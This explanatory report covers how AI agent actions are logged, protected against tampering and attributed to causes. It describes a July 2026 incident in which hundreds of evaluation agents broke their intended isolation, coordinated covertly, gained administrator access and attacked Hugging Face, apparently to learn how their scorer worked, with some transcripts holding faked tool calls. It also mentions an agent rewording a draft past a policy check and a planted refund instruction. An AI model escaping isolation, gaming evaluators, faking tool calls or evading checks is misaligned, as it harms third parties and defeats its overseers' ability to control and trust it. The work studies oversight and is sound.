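*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which proposes a rival system for recording agent actions, makes more specific criticisms. LangGraph can pause a run so that a person can step in, but Zhang objects that the pause produces no verifiable history. Zhang also describes the approval flag in OpenAI's software kit for agents as merely an on-off switch.

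These remarks date from February 2026 and describe approval controls, so they don't establish what either product's logs contain. "Verifiable" in Zhang's paper also means that an outsider can check the record cryptographically. A framework could log every pause and the person's answer and still fail that test. In the email case, such a log would show the approval, and the remaining dispute would be whether someone had edited the log.

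The Model Context Protocol specifies how agents connect to tools, and OpenTelemetry is a general standard for software traces that includes conventions for AI agents. A company can follow both and still choose which data to keep and for how long. What the record covers also depends on where the company collects the data. A log kept at the connection between agent and tool holds only what crosses that connection, so if the policy check runs earlier, the blocked draft never reaches the log.

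A company can find out what its installation stores by staging the email case. It would run a test agent with made-up data, make the policy check block one draft, approve a second, and look for all seven steps in the log. This would test the version and settings the company uses, which a critic's description or a vendor's documentation might not match.

Nian and colleagues propose publishing the answers in a standard format called an Auditability Card. The card states which actions and phases the system records, which rules a program can check, how much of the responsibility chain the record preserves, what protects the record, and what happens when logs are missing. They want agent frameworks to generate part of the card automatically from their settings. This would let a buyer compare two products before an incident, if someone checked the cards against real runs.

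### Scanning code and intercepting calls

*Auditable Agents* reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The findings come from Agent Audit, a tool that examines code without running it. The tool rated 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned functions that accept input from the language model without validating it.

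These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that if public projects fail basic security checks, they are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. This reasoning is plausible for whether a record can be trusted but weaker for whether it covers what happened, because a function that accepts dangerous input can still log that input in full. Five of the six projects come from papers published in 2023 or 2024, so they are a poor sample of the agents that companies run in 2026.

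The raw count may also include many false positives. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, the framework behind the deleted email setup, a later version of the same tool produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate design choices in how OpenClaw trusts its extensions. Of the remaining 65, the researchers list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. In one finding, a skill's instructions included downloading and running code from an unverified outside source, and that code would run outside any protected record.

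Aegis, the firewall for tool calls, is more direct evidence that better records are practical. It intercepts each tool call the model requests before the call runs, extracts the text from the arguments, and checks it against the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. In each case it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time, and the decision, and it treats blocks and approvals as separate states.

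In the email case, Aegis should therefore record the blocked draft, the reworded version and the approval, which are the steps missing from the company's log. It would probably not record everything, because an interception layer captures only what passes through it. If the third-party skill contacted the outside service from its own code, that call might leave no entry.

Nian and colleagues report the following results for Aegis.

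| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks chosen by the researchers | All 48 blocked |
| 500 harmless tool calls | 1.2% wrongly flagged, or 6 calls |
| Delay over 1,000 intercepted calls | 8.3 ms median; 99% took no more than 23.1 ms |

The delay is the most useful of these results. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a company could hardly object to full recording on grounds of speed. The blocking result is less informative. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and the researchers picked the attacks themselves. None of the figures measures action coverage or record fidelity, so the case that Aegis records well rests on its design.

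The results also pool all 14 agent frameworks, so they do not show whether an agent built with CrewAI leaves a fuller record than one built with LangGraph, or whether Aegis captures the same fields from both. The wider literature does not fill this gap. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain from an agent's sources through its steps to its output. Their catalogue is selective, so such a benchmark may exist outside it.

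Nian and colleagues describe a third tool for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the tool correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, a related measure of attribution fell to 21% to 24%, while the alternatives they tested reached at most about 4%. The tool might show whether agent A or agent B wrote the sentence in the email containing the private data, but it couldn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft.

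All three tools come from the same research group, as disclosed in the paper. The tools are open source, and the group asks for independent replication. All the evidence comes from open-source projects, so it is weak evidence about commercial products, which may have audit features that are not visible in public code.

### The Hugging Face incident

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 tested record-keeping on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation and meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers then each tried to reconstruct what had happened.

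AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later published a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the agents happened to leave in an online workspace they had used to run code, so its account depended on those logs.

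Reading that record was also difficult. The Record reported that Hugging Face found its forensic work blocked and turned to an AI model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI models without the restrictive safety filters.

The outside researchers had far more material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources, a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (the short units of text that language models process).

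The difference in context led to different explanations of why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from the actions that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. An agent's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to its behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues could compare it with what hundreds of agents told each other. An auditor with only a list of actions, even a perfect one, could not have chosen between the two explanations.

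Wijk and colleagues also used the two records to estimate how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They judged that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts had captured only a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some appeared to end early.

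This estimate of action coverage comes from a real incident and was possible only because the board provided a list of actions that did not depend on the transcripts. The sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way. The estimate also covers only messages on the main board, not everything the agents did. The agents also used other channels, although the researchers believe those carried a small minority of the traffic.

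Which transcripts the researchers received depended on how OpenAI searched for them. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board, which returned 1,196. The additional transcripts had existed all along, so an auditor who relied on the first selection would have underestimated the size of the incident.

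The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but none gave times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering these was not feasible with the time and computing power available. By Proposition 1, the transcripts alone could not show whether a rule about which of two agents acted first had been followed. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times by another method and checked it against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could do this because the action times had left traces elsewhere, which an unrecorded approval might not do.

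The researchers do not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They had no transcripts from the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which was outside their remit. In about 7% of the transcripts they did have, the agents had faked tool calls, which is a problem of tampering rather than coverage.

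The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain. They also could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents, because the analysis used one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

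### From violation to discovery

A complete record is of little use to an injured party if nobody looks at it. Nian and colleagues define *audit detection latency* as the time between a violation and the earliest moment at which someone could detect it from the record. People can take much longer than this to find the violation.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) gives dates for comparing the two.

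| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the evaluation and its improvised message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to the administrator access, and they take the service offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
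| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate again |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Responders took nine days to find the administrator access, and nine days also passed between the start of the compromise at Hugging Face and the discovery of who was behind it. Much of the evidence was in the transcripts and on the message board from the beginning. Each company had held part of the evidence for days before OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among some preserved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

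The report acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Responders had linked the June activity to a message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to incident response leaders in early July. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents used for internal coding, not that of agents in research evaluations. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.

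OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also not have been enough by itself, because the people who received the 27 June alert correctly identified the evaluation and the message board but let the run continue.

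## Whether the record can be trusted

A log can contain an entry for every action and still mislead, as with the faked tool calls in some of the Hugging Face transcripts. If OpenAI had signed every transcript as soon as its software wrote it, the signatures would have protected the fake calls along with the real ones.

People often call a record "trustworthy" without saying which of four properties they mean. A record is *unaltered* if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It is *complete* if no entry is missing. It is *correctly attributed* if each entry comes from the party it names, and *true* if events happened as the entries describe.

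The log of the disclosed email could be untrustworthy for any of three reasons. The company might edit or delete the entry for the blocked draft. Someone else might write an entry under agent B's name. Or B might report that it had run the redaction step when it had not, and the entry would then be false even though B wrote it and no one altered it.

### A log of five entries

Suppose the log has the five entries in the table below. A hash chain links them by computing each digest from the entry's content and the previous digest:

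hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is a digest function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the content of entry *i*, ‖ joins two strings, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The last digest, h₅, is called the head and depends on every byte in the log.

Now suppose the company changes "blocks" to "passes" in entry 3. The digests in the table are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
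|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B queries the customer records | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The skill calls the outside service | 40ab | 40ab |
| 3 | The policy check blocks the first draft | d93f | 15c8 |
| 4 | The employee approves the second draft | 8e02 | a77b |
| 5 | The mail system sends the email | b6d4 | 3f90 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find that the last three digests no longer match. The check requires no key and no permission from the company, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record*, which describes an open-source recorder of this kind.

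A more careful company would delete entry 3, renumber the two entries after it, and recompute their digests. Every digest in the remaining four-entry log would then match, and nothing in the file would show that there had been a fifth entry. Recomputing the digests would also hide the edit.

To catch this, an outsider must already have two numbers from the original log, the count (5) and the head (b6d4). The count alone is not enough, because the company could add a harmless entry to bring the total back to five, but the head would still differ. As the log grows, the outsider uses the saved count to find the entry whose digest should match the saved head. The outsider never needs to see the log's contents, but does need to collect the numbers often, because the company can delete any entry made since the last visit without leaving a trace.

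Signatures help only if the company doesn't hold all the keys. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed those exact bytes, so a company that holds every key can re-sign the rebuilt chain. But if the employee's own device had signed entry 4 together with the digest of entry 3, the company couldn't remove entry 3 without losing the employee's approval.

A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one entry without reading the others. The software computes a digest of each entry separately, L₁ to L₅, and then combines them in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Leaving out some marker bytes that real logs add, the steps are:

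P = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), Q = H(L₃ ‖ L₄), R = H(P ‖ Q), root = H(R ‖ L₅)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company hands over the entry with L₄, P and L₅. The verifier computes L₃, Q, R and the root, and compares the result with a root it already holds. Giving out the root commits the company to the entries beneath it. These proofs stay small as the log grows. In Zhang's system, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, or 14 digests of 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that an older version of the log forms the beginning of the current one, so the company has only added entries since then.

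Records that use Merkle trees still need an outside party. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges the same weakness in its hash chain.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each log would pass every check by itself. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

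### The four-level scale

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on four levels. The last column of the table applies each level to the company that wants to hide entry 3, and is not part of their scale.

| Level | Protection | Could the company hide entry 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing reveals a change | Yes, by editing or deleting it |
| 1, append-only | The store does not allow deletion or reordering, but no cryptography binds the entries | Only if it can get round the store's controls |
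| 2, hash-chained | Each digest depends on the one before | Yes, by rebuilding the chain, unless an outsider holds an earlier head |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can verify signatures on entries or batches without relying on the original system | Yes, by rebuilding and re-signing, if it holds all the keys and no outsider holds an earlier head |

The scale ranks mechanisms without accounting for who controls them. A level 1 log stored by an independent firm could therefore be harder to delete than a level 3 log whose keys the company holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if it runs inside the operator's own systems. Aegis reaches level 3, but a buyer would still need to ask who holds its signing key.

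Even so, most existing approaches score poorly on the scale. Only two of those that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

The recorder's location may matter more than the level. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment from another preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain protects whatever the software writes, even if it is false or incomplete.

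### Filing a record with an outsider

Mih and colleagues distinguish two tiers of assurance. A *self-attested* record is signed by the agent or its operator and held by an interested party. An *anchored* record is also registered with a transparency service, an outside register that issues proof of filing. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general design for such services.

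In the email case, the company would sign its record and send the service either the whole record or a digest of it. The service would apply its registration policy, log the statement and return a receipt. A customer who trusts neither the company nor its agent could later check the record against the receipt.

The receipt proves that a signed claim with this exact content existed when the company filed it. The receipt is just as valid if the record lists a redaction step that never ran.

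The receipt does not prove that the company filed everything, either. Mih and colleagues also acknowledge that a second, contradictory record could exist elsewhere. Their draft lists "non-equivocation" among the things a receipt lets an outsider verify, but this presumably means only that one service cannot show different versions of its own register.

The receipt's value depends on when the company files the record. A company that files within minutes of sending the email has to commit to its account before it knows whether anyone will complain or which details will matter. If it files after the complaint, it can shape the record first and still get a genuine receipt.

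### Detecting what is missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that signatures cannot show that a log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, agent B sent only the approved email. In the second, it also sent another email, which the company left out of the log. The company submits the same entries in both cases, with the same signatures and the same head, so no check on those entries can distinguish the two histories.

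The proof implies that accusing an agent and clearing it require different evidence. An investigator who wants to refute the claim that B stayed within its permissions needs one authenticated email outside those permissions and a complete list of what B was allowed to do. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

Separate recorders could supply some of these. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing them at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel in order, and the system continuously publishes digests to an outside log. If someone removes entry 3, the jump from 2 to 4 shows the deletion, and the published digests prevent the company from renumbering the rest unnoticed. This works only where a recorder is present, so a call that the third-party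 skill makes from its own code would leave no gap in the numbers.

The other party to an action can also keep a record. Under Mih's proposal for bilateral attestation, each organisation signs its part of an exchange and holds proof of the other's part. If the company deleted its entry for the call to the outside service, the service would still hold the company's signed request. The blocked draft is harder to protect this way because it never left the company.

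### What hardware attestation adds

So far, the investigator has had to assume that the company ran the recorder it claims it did. Hardware attestation is meant to provide evidence that the claim is true. A security chip called a trusted platform module stores measurements of a machine's software in special registers. It can sign a statement of the registers' values, called a quote, with a key that stays in the chip.

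Mih and colleagues describe a test that ties a quote to a particular agent action. Starting from a register filled with zeros, the software adds the digest of the action's response:

register = SHA-256(32 zero bytes ‖ response digest)

The chip then signs a quote that commits to this value. An auditor recomputes the value from the action record and compares it with the quote. A match links the outcome in the record to the machine the chip measured. If the chip has also measured the recorder and the agent software, the auditor can check whether the company swapped in a version that skips blocked drafts.

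The auditor must also check that the quote is fresh, because a company could otherwise present an old one. Even a fresh quote doesn't show that the policy was adequate or that the recorder captured every event. Nor does it show that the record is true, since approved software can accurately record an agent's false statement.

The tests in the draft used a virtual chip, which is software that imitates a physical chip. They included real quote formats, signatures and deliberately faulty cases, so they are evidence that the checking procedure works. But the virtual chip's key does not trace back to a manufacturer, and Mih and colleagues state that the tests establish no hardware-rooted guarantee. A company that controlled the computer might also control the virtual chip.

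### Audita's guarantees against tampering

Most of these schemes let an investigator detect tampering, but don't specify what to conclude about responsibility afterwards. Du and Chen address this in Audita. Each party signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. At fixed intervals, a recorder seals a batch of messages under a Merkle root, and outside parties such as the insurer and regulator hold the same root as the operator.

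After an incident, Audita sorts the messages into three sets. Certified messages pass every check, and suspect messages fail at least one. A message is missing if a citation, delivery receipt or sealed batch refers to it but nobody can produce it. Only certified messages count as evidence. Audita then scores each party's causal involvement from 0 to 1, giving a range if messages are missing.

The paper's Proposition 3 concerns a party whose own messages all verify. Adding forged messages that fail the checks changes no part of the verdict. Deleting messages can widen the party's range of involvement but can never raise its lower end, so a saboteur can't use deletion to increase the minimum involvement that the evidence establishes for an innocent party.

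Theorem 3 covers the opposite attack, in which someone destroys evidence to protect a culprit. Any edit that lowers the culprit's minimum involvement leaves a list of the missing messages and their authors, and the culprit's maximum involvement never falls below the original minimum. The same applies to evidence that the culprit breached a duty.

Suppose two parties each issue a command that would have been enough to cause an accident. With a full record, each party's degree of involvement is ½. If someone deletes the second party's command from the record, the first party's degree becomes a range from ½ to 1, because its command might have been the only cause. The second party's degree becomes a range from 0 to ½, with its missing command flagged.

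Deleting evidence therefore doesn't clear the second party, but it may still help that party. If the tribunal acts only on the minimum involvement, the deletion removes its case against the party. Whether destroying evidence is beneficial depends on how the tribunal treats the flag.

Du and Chen tested both attacks in simulation. They measured error as the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility.

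| Attack | Signed and sealed record | Copy without signatures or seals |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | Error of 0.000 | Error of up to 0.365; an innocent party framed in all 450 trials |
| Deleted messages, 450 cases | Error of at most 0.122; the range always contained the true value and every deletion was flagged | No figure given |

The zero follows from the design, since Audita discards forged messages before analysis. Du and Chen call Proposition 3 a "mechanism check". The deletion results are more informative about how much precision an investigator would lose, although they come from simulated incidents. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle at 393 bytes per signed message.

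The guarantees assume, among other things, that nobody steals a signing key. A thief with agent B's key could write messages that pass every check and appear to come from B. If an insider signs a lie with their own key, Audita still correctly attributes the lie to that person. The guarantees also cover only sealed batches, so a compromised recorder could lose a message before the next seal.

Audita also assumes that parties influence each other only through the recorded channel. This condition is hard for language-model agents to meet because they may share files or memory. If agent A left an instruction in a shared file and B followed it, the record might contain no message from A to cite. When Du and Chen moved 31% of coordination off the channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign excess responsibility to anyone in 1,200 trials.

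### Recovery without logs

Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' text remains. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) introduces implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in that text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the odds of the tokens it chooses. A trusted auditor with a registry of the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against the keys, and looks for points where the best match changes.

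Nian and colleagues report that the method matched 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, with the agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 0.814 to 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, though this doesn't reveal which agents communicated out of view.

The agent-level figure for text without identifiers is much lower, at 21.51% to 24.45%, but it is not directly comparable with the token figures. *Auditable Agents* does not define the measure. If it were simple accuracy with four to six agents, random guessing would score 17% to 25%. The alternative methods scored far below that, which suggests that the measure is stricter or that those methods often gave no answer. Either way, the result is too weak to support a finding against a particular agent.

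The company must also install the method before the agents write anything. In the email case, it would probably work worst on the customer's data, since an agent copying a name or account number has little freedom to choose other tokens. It can't repair a tampered log. Nian and colleagues tested accidental damage and left deliberate attacks on the signal as an open problem.

### Private data in the record

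A full log of the disclosed email would contain another copy of the private data. Nian and colleagues answer the objection that auditability is too invasive by arguing that companies can record selectively, redact or encrypt what they record, and store digests in place of content. Mih and colleagues recommend that a company be able to file only a digest with the transparency service and keep the content under its own controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the content by default and lets the holder reveal individual events.

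The system in *aiAuthZ* deletes encrypted content after a set period but keeps the digests and decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain.

These techniques largely work for showing that a record is unaltered, but they fail when the auditor needs to know what it contained. A digest of the email can confirm that a given text is the one B sent, but only if somebody still has the text. Once the company erases it, nobody can tell from the log whether B disclosed anything in the email.

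A digest doesn't always hide the content either. There are at most a billion nine-digit identity numbers, so someone who finds the plain digest of one can recover the number by trying them all on an ordinary computer. Mixing a secret random value into the digest prevents this, but then someone must keep that value for the auditor. The same digest in two records also reveals that both concern the same action. Mih and colleagues therefore recommend separate or encrypted identifiers where nobody needs to link the records.

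Redaction depends on recognising what is private. According to Zorz, halo-record redacts its summaries by matching common formats for secrets and personal data. This should catch a card number, but probably not a sentence about a customer's illness.

Selective disclosure is also a problem because the party revealing the entries is often the one under investigation. The company could open entries 1, 2, 4 and 5 and keep entry 3 encrypted. The chain would show that entry 3 exists, but the investigator could read it only if the company agreed or someone else had the key. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

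## What caused the outcome

Even a complete and unaltered log shows only the order of events, not which of them caused the outcome. In the log of the disclosed email, agent B's query of the customer records comes first, but the private data came from the outside service, so B might have disclosed it even if it had never made the query.

The cause of a harmful action can be an earlier step than the one that carried it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a customer message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, so a developer who blamed the call would fix the wrong thing.

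Counting events across many traces doesn't establish what caused an outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, analysed a benchmark of 24,000 agent runs. In the attack runs, harmful instructions reached the agents through responses from outside services or through local sources such as files and memory. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local sources, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local sources.

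### The but-for test

Courts usually start by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. If the mail system sends nothing without approval, the employee's approval was a but-for cause of the disclosure. So was the skill's call to the outside service, because without it B would have had no private data to copy.

The test gives poor results in some well-known situations. Du and Chen built a simulated factory to study them. In the simulation, an accident means that a robot comes within half a metre of a worker. The following cases are adapted from that factory.

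Suppose two planning agents each order a robot to speed up, and an accident follows. Both orders take effect, and either alone would have caused the accident, a situation called overdetermination. If either planner had sent nothing, the other's order would still have caused the accident, so neither planner counts as a cause under the but-for test.

Preemption occurs when one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose planner 1's order reaches the robot and causes an accident while planner 2's identical order is still in a queue. Without planner 1's order, planner 2's would have caused the same accident a moment later. By the test, planner 1 did not cause the accident, even though the robot acted only on planner 1's order.

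In the last case, a sensor reports that a worker has entered the corridor. A supervising agent should order a halt but doesn't, and the robot continues under an ordinary order to move. The test can handle this omission if an investigator thinks to ask what a halt would have done. A program that deletes log entries one at a time to see which matter will miss the omission, because the log has no entry for an order that was never given.

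Omissions are the most pressing of these problems in practice. Of the 42 public records of robot accidents that Du and Chen collected, 11 involved a missing safeguard and 7 involved a machine starting unexpectedly during maintenance, which they also model as an omission, namely a missing halt. None of the 42 involved overdetermination, where each of two causes is sufficient on its own. Du and Chen included it because lawyers and philosophers treat it as a central hard case. It may be more common among language-model agents, since companies often give several agents the same task.

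### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that can handle these cases. Du and Chen's Audita uses the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An investigator first lists the relevant variables, such as whether each order took effect, and states how each one depends on the others. A set of events X is then a cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

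1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. If the events in X had been different, the outcome would not have happened, provided that some set W of other variables stays frozen at its actual values. W can be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty and X contains a single event, this is the but-for test. Freezing variables solves preemption. Halpern's example is two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the investigator freezes that fact and supposes that Suzy didn't throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Nothing the investigator could freeze makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not Billy throws. By the same reasoning, planner 1 is a cause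 when planner 2's order was still in the queue.

When both planners' orders took effect, freezing doesn't make either order a cause by itself. Only removing both orders prevents the accident, so the pair is the cause, and each order is part of it. The third condition excludes irrelevant events from the cause, such as a status message that planner 1 sent at the same time.

The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Chockler and Halpern show this in *Responsibility and Blame* with the same rock-throwing example. If the model includes the throws but not the hits, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy, and both children count as causes. Similarly, if a log recorded the orders but not whether each took effect, the queued order would look like a second sufficient cause.

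Omissions raise a different difficulty, because if a missing halt can be a cause, so can the inaction of a visitor who walked past the emergency stop. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argues that causation involves more than the equations between variables, and adds a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) notes that people's views of what is normal are known to affect what they call a cause. Audita uses a simpler rule, creating a variable for a missing action only if a party had a registered duty to act. This excludes the visitor, but a company could also keep an omission out of the causal analysis by never registering the duty.

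Halpern acknowledges that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, so a party to a dispute could reject Audita's definition. Du and Chen's best answer is a proof that, in the kind of model Audita builds, the definition identifies the same causes as a test from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome.

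### Degrees of responsibility

An investigator can use the definition to determine whether something was a cause, but not how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern measure a cause's importance by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 5–4, each of the five winning voters has a degree of 1.

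Audita uses an equivalent formula for the modified definition:

ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

Here X* is a minimal set of messages or missing actions that counts as a cause, W* is the set of variables frozen to show this, and the bars mean the number of items in each set. A party's degree is the highest ρ of any cause that includes one of its messages or missing actions, or 0 if there is no such cause. In the 11–0 election, at least six votes must change to reverse the result, which again gives 1/6.

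| Case | X* | W* | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners' orders take effect | Both orders together | Empty | ½ for each planner |
| Planner 2's order is still in the queue | Planner 1's order | Empty | 1 for planner 1, 0 for planner 2 |
| The supervisor never orders a halt | The missing halt; separately, the order to move | Empty | 1 for the supervisor, 1 for the sender of the order to move |

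W* is empty in the queue case because Audita removes planner 2's order before calculating anything. Without that step, the investigator would have to freeze the fact that the order never took effect, and planner 1's degree of responsibility would be 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Chockler and Halpern also give Suzy ½. Unlike Audita's higher figure, ½ takes into account the backup that was about to cause the same harm.

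Du and Chen's preemption scenario doesn't test this choice. A halt cancels the first dangerous order, and a later order causes the accident. The first order could no longer have caused harm, so the ordinary but-for test also gives the right answer.

The degrees in the table add up to 1, 1 and 2. They need not sum to 1 because each measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, and an outcome can depend entirely on several parties at once. If a dispatcher had passed on both planners' orders and a robot controller had carried them out, the dispatcher and controller would each also have a degree of 1, and the total would be 3. Audita uses the label "conduit" for a party that faithfully relays a message, to distinguish it from the party that originated the order. An insurer couldn't use these degrees to divide a loss of €90,000, because in the missing-halt case the supervisor's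 operator and the sender of the order to move would each owe the full amount.

The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. A separate measure, the degree of blame, is based on what each marksman knew and is 1/10 for all of them.

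### How Audita finds causes

Audita applies the definition to signed messages in four steps.

1. It starts from the harmful outcome and follows the citations between messages backwards, which collects every message with a path to the outcome.
2. A gate removes messages that had no effect. The author of each message states what effect it should have, and the gate checks whether the recorded state of the world shows that effect and a chain from there to the outcome.
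3. Audita searches the remaining messages and registered omissions for minimal causes and calculates the degrees.
4. It reruns the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

The search time roughly doubles with each added candidate, rising from 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidates to 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. An investigator would have to simplify an incident like the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had roughly 700 participating agents, before using this method.

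The gate can also remove too much. In the email case, the stated effect of B's first draft was to send an email. The policy check blocked it, so the gate would remove the draft from the analysis. That is correct if the question is which text disclosed the data. But B reworded the email because of the block, and may have learned from the failed attempt how to get past the check. Du and Chen found a related fault in a version of their own gate, which automatically removed halt orders and so missed accidents in which a halt had caused harm by changing the timing.

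### Whether a citation shows a cause

Audita treats a citation as an agent's admission that it acted because of the cited message. This is reasonable for ordinary software with a fixed rule, such as a dispatcher that forwards every order it receives. It is doubtful for a language model, because a model that generates its own citations is explaining its own behaviour, and such explanations can be wrong. Audita also rejects any order that cites nothing, so an agent that can't identify its reasons still has to cite something, perhaps everything it has read or only the latest message.

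These errors affect the verdict. Suppose a dispatcher acted on orders from both planners but cited only planner 1. Planner 2 would drop from ½ to 0, and Audita would propose planner 1 as the sole cause. A true rerun without planner 1's order would still end in an accident, so Audita would withhold the finding against planner 1. This prevents a false accusation but doesn't reveal planner 2's part, because Audita does reruns only for causes it has already proposed. Du and Chen present the extra information in citations as an advantage over ordinary transcripts, but it is an advantage only if the citations are accurate.

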